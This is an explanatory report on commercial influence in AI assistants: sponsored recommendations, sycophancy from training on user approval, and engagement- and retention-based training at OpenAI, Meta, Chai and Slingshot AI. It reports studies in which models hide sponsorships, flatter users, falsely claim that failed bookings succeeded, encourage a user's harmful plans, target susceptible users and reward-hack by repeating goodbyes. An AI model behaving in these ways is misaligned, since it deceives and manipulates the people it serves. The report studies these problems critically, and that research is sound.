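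A model that recommends a sponsor on its operator's instructions is arguably working properly. A travel agent may have preferred airlines too, and most people would accept that if they knew about it. But this does not justify hiding the sponsorship, which the models did in 65% of the relevant replies on average. Following the operator's instructions also does not fully explain the results. When told to act only in the customer's interest, most models became less likely to recommend the sponsor, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally became more likely to, often recommending it more than 90% of the time.

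*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten of which anyone can download. The downloadable models recommended the more expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, averaged 53%. Both mentioned a payday lender or payday loans in all 100 of their replies to the user in financial trouble.

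The replication also showed how easily such figures can be wrong. It used another language model to judge whether each reply recommended the sponsor. In a first attempt, this judge ran out of space before giving its verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% when it should have been around 65%. In another, the judge read the tested model's private reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" there, and wrongly concluded that the model had told the user about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was then 3% instead of about 96%. Comparing assistants by their scores on such tests therefore requires checking how the testers obtained them.

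Maier and colleagues then looked for a defence that an ordinary user could manage. The best was to ask the assistant for a neutral comparison table before its recommendation, which cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the downloadable models and from 53% to zero in OpenAI's. The table probably worked so well because the sponsored flight's only serious disadvantage was its price, which a table makes obvious. The researchers don't expect it to help with payday loans. Users also have to be suspicious already to ask for one.

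### Do shoppers notice?

These experiments measured what models recommend but not whether people follow the advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people do, in a study of 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 and expected to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an assistant running on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2.

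The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They varied how the assistant treated the sponsored books. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The last column gives the average share of the named books that were sponsored, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

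| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
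| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference by itself. The large increase came when the researchers told the assistant to persuade participants. Only 22% of participants reported noticing any bias in that case, and 15% did when the researchers also told the assistant to hide its aim. Most of those who noticed could say which books it had been promoting.

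The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers designed the experiment to detect effects of about 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. But more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book after a clear warning. Labels disclose that someone paid to promote a book, but not that the assistant has been playing down the others.

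The assistants wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and added caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books far more often. Conversations with more of these one-sided caveats were more likely to end in the choice of a sponsored book. The researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally, so they can't be sure that the caveats caused the choices. As in the flight experiment, the assistants rarely made things up.

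Participants didn't seem to regret their choices much. When offered a dollar in place of the book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose assistant had tried to persuade them. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and participants who were talked into one may have enjoyed it just as much. A real sponsor, however, may be paying because its product is more expensive or worse. On the other hand, people spending hundreds of dollars of their own money might resist persuasion more than people choosing a free book.

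### Checking a real assistant

An outsider who suspects a commercial assistant of favouring a sponsor can't read its system prompt, and a single answer reveals very little. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* reports that, when asked which phone had the best camera, Google's AI Overview named an Oppo and ChatGPT named an iPhone. The same assistant may also recommend different products when someone repeats a question. The paper argues that auditors should test the websites consumers use rather than the programming interfaces, which shoppers rarely use.

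An audit therefore needs many answers and something to compare them with. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain phone in 40 of 100 answers before its maker signs a deal with the assistant's owner, and in 60 of 100 afterwards. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the phone may have had good reviews in the meantime, or the assistant's owner may have updated the model. Auditors could rule out some of these explanations by tracking similar phones whose makers had no deal.

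Tests of answer quality are unlikely to reveal a sponsor's influence, because a chatbot can answer a question correctly and still promote a product. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early experiment in which a chatbot put personalised adverts in its replies, the instruction to advertise lowered scores by only about 2% on certain standard tests.

A hidden instruction is text, so an employee could leak it or a court could demand to see it. Wu and colleagues point out that a company could instead use a reward model to teach its assistant to favour sponsors. That preference would then be part of the model's internal numbers, and there would be no written instruction to find.

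## Is user behaviour already used to train assistants?

OpenAI and Meta have both trained chatbots on user signals, which are data on how users react to replies. Most of the signals we know about record approval, such as a thumbs up, a heart, or a choice between two answers. There is much less public evidence that companies reward their models for engagement, such as users spending an hour in conversation or coming back the next day. But engagement can also affect an assistant without being a reward in training.

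### Four ways in

Suppose many people use an assistant to practise Spanish, and its maker wants them to practise more often.

The company could add a feature, such as a daily reminder, without changing the model. It could run an A/B test of several versions of the model on different groups of users and release the one whose users return most. It could reward approval by training the model on users' ratings or their choices between replies. If learners prefer "Excellent work!" to a list of six mistakes, the model will learn to point out fewer mistakes. Or the company could reward use by training the model to write more replies like those after which people kept talking or came back the next day. The model might then learn to end every correction by offering another exercise.

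Both kinds of reward change the model's internal numbers directly, in many small steps. Reminders and A/B tests don't change them, though an A/B test's results determine which set of numbers everyone gets.

A company can do all of these at once, and the results can look alike to outsiders. If the Spanish learners return more often after the company trains on their ratings, that doesn't mean it trained on their return visits.

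### Features that bring people back

Morning briefings, scheduled tasks and chatbots that message users first all belong in this category, and we can learn little about training from them. A Meta feature is harder to classify.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These characters are meant for entertainment and company rather than general assistance. Meta first let users ask a character for a picture. In a week-long A/B test, this raised "engagement breadth", a measure of how regularly people used the characters, by 1.7%. In the next version, the model could also send pictures unprompted to enrich the conversation. Breadth rose by another 2.1%, although that version had other improvements too.

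Meta could tell from users' behaviour that the picture-sending feature worked. But it had to train the model to decide when to send a picture, and for that it used examples on which several reviewers agreed that a picture suited the moment.

### How HH reached ChatGPT's users

The best-documented case of choosing between finished versions of a model is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed it for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

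OpenAI did not always pay much attention to how often people used its products. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because colleagues who cared about research didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the company.

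For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and gave them to samples of users. Users preferred the replies of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company's A/B tests look at ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", but gives no figures for HH.

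HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees told the New York Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that some testers felt something was slightly wrong but were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, managers went ahead with HH because its numbers were favourable, despite the staff's unfavourable judgement.

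OpenAI released HH to everyone on 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to curb the flattery, and on Monday it began withdrawing HH completely, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI returned ChatGPT to GG, a version from late March. This only partly fixed the problem, since GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

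The A/B test correctly showed that people liked HH and came back to it, but not why. A user who returns because the model solved a problem is counted the same as one who returns because it flattered them. An average can also hide a minority who strongly dislike a change, and that minority complained loudly after the release.

### Selection without a reward

The effect of choosing one version of a model from a handful can build up over repeated rounds. Suppose the versions' daily return rates vary at random, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of five will, on average, be about 1.2 points above the mean. If engineers build the next five versions from that winner and choose again, for five rounds in total, the rate will rise by nearly 6 points, even though they never used return as a reward in training.

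These numbers are invented. The real effect would be smaller because tests are noisy, easy improvements run out, and a company has other reasons for choosing a version. But five rounds is realistic, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

Meta deliberately developed its AI characters to increase engagement, according to Nie and colleagues. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released eight more versions, testing each for a week against the one in use. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much people used the characters if they used them at all.

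A company can also leave the model unchanged and use user behaviour to choose its system prompt. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, does this in repeated rounds. Software analyses recent conversations and proposes new prompts, clinicians review one to three of them, and an A/B test compares those with the current prompt. The main measure is whether users return the next day. Slingshot AI first rejects any prompt that does worse on its tests for safety or sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process when it approved HH, and has since said it was adding one.

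### Why HH flattered people

The A/B test helps explain why OpenAI released HH, but the flattery came from training. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it gave more detail a few days later.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

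To see how that could happen, suppose someone asks about opening the cereal café and the model tries two replies. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.7.

| Reply | Main signal 80%, thumbs 20% | Main signal 50%, thumbs 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.64 + 0.06 = **0.70** | 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 |
| Flattering | 0.40 + 0.14 = 0.54 | 0.25 + 0.35 = **0.60** |

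With these invented scores, the flattering answer scores higher once the main signal's share falls below about 57%. Similarly, in a feed, a higher weight on replies can put a complaint about taxes above a bread recipe. This can happen even if the engineers don't want flattery and the thumbs data accurately reflects what people liked.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. According to the New York Times, the teams that later examined HH found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In both accounts, the flattery came from a reward for approval. OpenAI used data on return visits later, when it chose HH over the other versions. Describing HH as a model trained to maximise engagement therefore confuses its training with its selection.

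OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't say how it would measure this. Asking people a month later whether ChatGPT's advice had been any good would be a better check on flattery than a thumbs up, whereas counting how many people were still using ChatGPT would reward retention.

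### Millions of choices a day

GPT-4o was trained on user signals before HH. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, December 2025) reported that a shift towards user feedback had helped to make the model sycophantic and had also greatly increased engagement. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a longer text of the article, which explains the method.

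ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies to the same message and asks which is better. It did this millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the choices. OpenAI's internal name for the approach was LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

A choice of this kind is better evidence than a thumbs up. Few people rate replies, and those who do may be reacting to the topic or to the whole conversation. When one person chooses between two answers to the same question, the topic and the conversation are the same for both. But it's still a judgement made on the spot. Someone asking about chest pain can tell which answer is clearer or kinder, but often can't tell which is medically right.

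Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals were little better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI then entered one anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where people ask two unnamed models a question and pick the better answer, it did far better than the company had expected. This makes sense because LM Arena measures almost exactly what LUPO trained the model to do.

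Use of ChatGPT rose as well. One person who had worked on the model described a "'wow' bump" in daily users, though the article gives no figure. Some employees warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because GPT-4o had been a success. Training again rewarded preferred replies, and the rise in daily users was a result. But staff could follow that rise on internal dashboards, so they knew that training on preferences was good for growth.

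In early December 2025, with Google's Gemini gaining ground, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, took this to mean that OpenAI would rely on user feedback instead of professional checks to boost engagement, even if that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The quoted parts of the memo don't fully support this reading. Altman's example of better use was that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena", which ranks models by the replies people prefer. "User signals" could also include return visits, but the quotations don't show that he meant them.

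OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. It also said it had adjusted its training to stop feedback from influencing later models too much. It didn't disclose how much weight feedback now has.

Some people liked GPT-4o so much that they complained when OpenAI replaced it with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, and their complaints led Altman to restore it for paying subscribers. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated was perhaps 100,000 people.

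### Meta trains for hearts

Meta has published a more exact account of training on user approval, including what happened when it gave approval more weight. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one.

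The researchers chose hearts over other signals partly because hearts predicted retention. When the share of a new user's first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active 8 to 14 days later were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower. These are correlations, so the hearts may not have caused anyone to stay. A cheerful person might give more hearts and also be more likely to return. Still, choosing hearts partly for this reason means that Meta valued approval partly as a proxy for retention.

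Next, they trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users had given that version hearts. Then they used it, together with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's language models. Three versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and Meta randomly assigned users of its live product to one of them.

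| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received 28% more hearts and the moderate one 9.7% more. The 9.7% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although many came from the same people.

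Both trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell in both versions, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

The model learned to say goodbye because goodbyes tended to get hearts. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages in the data containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. In the worst examples, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

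Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Critics of engagement usually worry about the opposite effect, since a model trained to prolong conversations would presumably ask more. This difference is a good practical reason not to treat training for approval as the same thing as training for engagement.

Han and colleagues thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance. Their experiment shows that Meta trained such models and gave them to real users, but it does not show that either model became the standard Meta AI.

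### Rewards for staying or returning

The same researchers say a company could also train on whether users continue a conversation or come back the next day, and they name retention as a future target. They warn that retention is hard to predict from a reply. Whether someone opens an app tomorrow depends on their work, their mood and many other things besides the last reply they read.

Meta has used a shorter-term measure for its characters. Nie and colleagues trained one model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes of a reply, and another to predict a thumbs up. To make training examples, they had a character model write several replies to a real message, then kept the highest-scoring reply if its score was high enough. The main score was based on the choices of annotators, who had picked the more engaging of two replies. The two predictions also contributed to the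 ranking, so whether people kept talking had a secondary influence on what the model learned.

The researchers decided not to use either prediction as a direct reward. People often skip the thumbs up when a character asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs up would learn to stop asking. People also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, among the thanks and compliments. Predicting whether someone will write again has the same weakness as predicting replies in a feed, because people respond when they are annoyed as well as when they are delighted.

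The clearest case of training an assistant on whether users return is Slingshot AI's Ash. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses a conversation to predict 39 things the user might do, such as reach an insight, agree, complain, stop the session or return within a certain number of days. The researchers combined the predictions into a weighted sum, like the one a feed uses to rank posts, but used it to train the assistant rather than to pick items for one user. They took replies that had scored badly in real conversations, had the assistant write alternatives, and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring alternative to the lowest.

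They then compared the new model with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. With the new model, the share of users who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.60. Its users also expressed more appreciation and reported more insights. The score combined return visits with many other behaviours, and the test compared only the finished model with the old one, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from rewarding return visits.

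Rewarding a model only for users coming back worked poorly. In trials with simulated users, choosing replies only for predicted return raised the estimated retention rate by 0.78 points, compared with 1.54 for a score combining 26 behaviours. The predictions of return were almost the same for every candidate reply, so the model had little to learn from. Choosing replies only for whether the user would agree with them raised the estimate by 1.47 points, nearly as much as the combined score. The researchers trust the order of these results more than their size, because models simulated the users and estimated the retention figures.

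If the order holds elsewhere, a company that wants people to come back may do better to reward approval than to reward return visits. It could then truthfully say that it doesn't train on retention. The difference between the two signals is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, especially since Meta chose hearts partly because they were linked with retention. In such a case, the company's reason for choosing a signal is what matters, and that is usually harder to find out than which signal it chose.

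### What the companies disclose

Users of ChatGPT and Gemini can keep their chats out of training, but if a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. A person who presses thumbs down to complain about bad medical advice could therefore unknowingly let OpenAI train on everything they said about their illness in that conversation.

Anthropic uses chats to improve Claude if the user's settings allow it, but excludes incognito chats. When a user presses thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation.

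These policies cover which data a company may use, but not what it rewards, so the same permission to train would cover three different uses of a conversation. The conversation can supply a difficult question for the model to practise on, with a specialist judging the answers. It can also become part of a test. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor in especially challenging conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI was using those complaints to check accuracy, which is close to the opposite of rewarding flattery. Finally, the company could reward the model based on what the user did next.

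Outsiders also can't tell from a model's replies whether it was trained on user behaviour. If an assistant ends every answer by offering to do more, its maker may have rewarded longer conversations, or paid raters may have found the offers helpful. To tell which, outsiders would need a list of the reward signals and their weights, like those X has published for its feed.

| How engagement can get in | Shown for general assistants | Shown for more specialised chatbots | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
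|---|---|---|---|
| Features | OpenAI cited strong engagement when it replaced Pulse with tasks | Meta's characters send unrequested pictures | The full set of measures by which it judges a feature |
| Choice between versions | OpenAI released HH after users preferred it and returned more often | Meta chose character models, and Slingshot AI chose Ash's prompts, by engagement or return | How much return now counts when it chooses a model |
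| Reward for approval | OpenAI trained on thumbs and head-to-head choices; Meta trained test versions on hearts | Meta used predicted thumbs up to pick training examples | The current weight on user feedback |
| Reward for longer use or return | No confirmed case | Meta used predicted continuation to pick training examples; Slingshot AI trained Ash partly on return | Whether "long-term user satisfaction" includes return visits |

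## What does a language model learn when it is rewarded for approval or engagement?

When a company rewards a model for approval or engagement, what the model learns depends on which replies earn the reward and how strongly the training reinforces them.

### The training objective

In its usual form, this training looks for the model that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π₀)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is a reply, and r is the reward for that reply. E stands for the average over many conversations and replies. The model in training, π, gives each possible reply a probability, and π₀ is the model before this training began. D is the distance between the two, known as the KL divergence:

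D(π, π₀) = E[ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

The distance is zero if each reply has the same probability under both models. It grows as the new model becomes more likely to write replies that the old one would rarely have written. Companies include this penalty because a reward model is trained on fairly ordinary replies, so its scores for very unusual ones are unreliable. The number β sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given change.

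Nie and colleagues used such a penalty when they trained Meta's AI characters, but their π₀ was a moving average that included later versions of the model. This slows the model's drift but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go.

Suppose someone asks why their bicycle brakes squeal, and the model tries three replies. The first explains the cause and the cure. The second does the same, a little less clearly, and offers to help check the rest of the bike. The third mentions one possible cause and promises to reveal a surprising second one if the user describes the noise. The reward is

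r = helpfulness + w · engagement

where engagement is the predicted chance that the user writes again. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Engagement | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.90** | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Answer plus offer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | **1.05** | 1.55 |
| Teaser | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.85 | **1.75** |

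Each weight gives a different reply the highest score. With the small weight, the top reply is one that many cyclists would be happy to get, and the teaser scores highest only when w exceeds 1. An engagement term can therefore look harmless, or even useful, when a company first tries it.

The penalty decides how much the winner matters. For any reward, the model that maximises the objective gives each reply a probability proportional to

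π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the starting model gives the full answer 60% of the time, the answer plus an offer 35% and the teaser 5%. With the same reward (w = 1.5), the trained model gives the teaser 7% of the time when β is 1 and 89% of the time when β is 0.05.

Approval can shift a model in the same way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on people's preferences makes a model agree with users more often. Let p be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the user, and g how much higher the average reward is for those replies than for the others. To a first approximation, training raises the share by p(1 − p)g/β. If 30% of replies agree, g is 0.2 and β is 1, the share rises by about 4 percentage points. A small average difference in reward is enough, so raters don't have to prefer flattery every time,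 or even know that they prefer it.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used 13 published versions of models from five families to look for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. The habit of dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. When the user's objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Post-training also includes imitating sample conversations, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone cause the habit. The researchers also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

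### One reply, a conversation or a return

The objective above rewards a single reply. Suppose a user complains that their laptop is slow. The assistant can guess at a cause, which earns 0.6 now and 0.3 for the next reply, when the guess turns out to be only partly right. Or it can ask when the trouble started, which earns 0.2 now and 0.9 for the next reply. If only the first reply counts, guessing wins. A reward for the whole conversation adds up the later rewards too, usually with a discount γ for each step:

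r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, the question earns 1.01 and the guess 0.87, so the model learns to ask.

That is an argument for longer horizons, but their benefit depends on what the company measures. If the model earns a point for every message the user sends, it can score highest by giving the repair instructions one step at a time.

A reward for a later return credits the model for something that happens after the conversation ends. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, defines this reward as 1 if the user comes back or does anything within a set time, and 0 otherwise. Because this is hard to optimise directly, the paper uses a proxy based on what users do after opening a recommended item. In the laptop example, a return reward could favour a repair that worked and earned the user's trust,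 or one that failed overnight and sent the user back for more help.

Most assistants are still trained to optimise only their next reply. Nie and colleagues kept each conversation fixed and trained only the last reply, and they list training over several turns as an open problem. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for users' wellbeing, argues that asking raters which reply is better overemphasises smoothness and immediate comfort. Slingshot AI instead scored each reply by predicting whether the user would come back, but this only partly corrects the short-term focus, because the model learns which individual replies tend to precede a return and not how to plan a conversation.

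### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these conversations longer. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a small model further trained on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it bland. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send.

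The researchers trained the reward model without asking anyone to rate replies. In the simplest version, they labeled the last reply before a user left as bad and all earlier replies as good. They had 50 million partial conversations to label this way, and training on more data kept making the reward model better at prolonging chats.

The chatbot itself learned nothing, because its weights did not change. This limited how much the scoring could affect what users saw. If the chatbot writes a certain kind of reply once in a hundred tries, at least one of the four candidates will be of that kind only about 4% of the time, so users can't see it more often than that, however highly it scores. Training the chatbot on the same scores would remove this limit, and the researchers planned to do so.

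The longest conversations were 70% longer than without a reward model. In a separate test, the researchers followed groups of new users for thirty days. They reported retention relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model, so a 30% gain would mean 13 users remaining for every 10 in that group.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will write again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
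| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding a model for avoiding replies that people rejected barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention twice as much as rewarding it for keeping people talking. This fits Slingshot AI's simulated trials, in which rewarding agreement improved retention more than rewarding predicted return visits did. Conversation length is therefore a poor stand-in for retention. The version that raised retention by 30% made conversations only 16.8% longer, although the paper's abstract presents that gain as the result of a 70% increase in length.

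The experiment is good evidence that rewarding a chatbot for engagement can change how real people use it. It is much weaker evidence about what the winning replies were like, because Irvine and colleagues measured use and ratings, not honesty or effects on users' lives. The paper is also unfinished in places, with an X where some numbers should be.

### Thumbs up from the wrong people

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on simulated user feedback and looked for harm. They started with Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs down, and trained the model on both.

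In one test, users asked the assistant to book a flight, a hotel or a table, and the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave low ratings when the assistant admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another test, people described temptations such as gambling or drugs and gave high ratings to encouragement. After training, the model told a pharmacist that her plan to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets was clever, and advised her on how to avoid notice. In two further tests, the model nudged undecided users towards harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

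Few real people would reward such advice, so the researchers made most users sensible. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and gave the others appropriate advice. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, similar to ChatGPT's stored memories, so the model could distinguish the two groups. Training changed θ, the internal numbers used for everyone, but the harmful behaviour appeared only when m, the material about one user, contained a cue that the user would reward it.

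The model could use almost any cue to tell the two groups apart. In one variation, their profiles differed only in whether the person liked red or blue, and the model learned to use that preference. In another, the profiles and opening messages gave no clue, so the model had to rely on the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

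This behaviour is easy to miss. A tester who read 100 conversations chosen at random would have a 13% chance of seeing none from the susceptible 2% of users. The targeted model also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which don't include such users.

The researchers tried two safeguards:

- **Adding safety data:** They mixed examples from ordinary safety training into every round, up to 75% of the data. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a company false confidence.
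- **Filtering:** They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking test, however, the model stopped lying and began to talk people out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter could see that the tool had failed, and its instructions warned it about hidden errors, but it still let many of these replies through.

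Williams and colleagues designed these situations so that bad behaviour would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that a tool that always fails is unrealistic. Their results show that a model can find and exploit a small group of users, but they don't measure how often this would happen in a real product. The booking test is the most realistic in one respect, because even a sensible user can't mark down a failure they can't see. The harm also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two, so the experiments don't confirm the common worry that optimising over longer conversations leads to worse manipulation.

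### Sales, votes and likes

A business may care more about whether users buy than about whether they like the assistant. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between two versions. The researchers then trained each model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the models' writing for false claims and other problems.

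The table gives the results of the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained model no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
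| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

The paper's abstract makes the results sound more dramatic. It reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but this is an increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or from about 23 to 27 of 1,024 pitches. It also pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, which in the paper's results came from the other training method, under which false claims rose by only 5.7%. The 188.6% rise in false social media posts is much larger in absolute terms, from about 17 posts to 49, but Llama's false posts fell on the same task.

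El and Zou repeated the work with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased again. On average, false claims in campaign statements did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. The pattern held only in part, so a company couldn't use it to predict what its own model would do.

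Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly as the tests with simulated shoppers had suggested. They chose the pitch that made them more likely to buy, so this doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them, and most of the pitches contained no false claims.

### Stronger pressure in 2026

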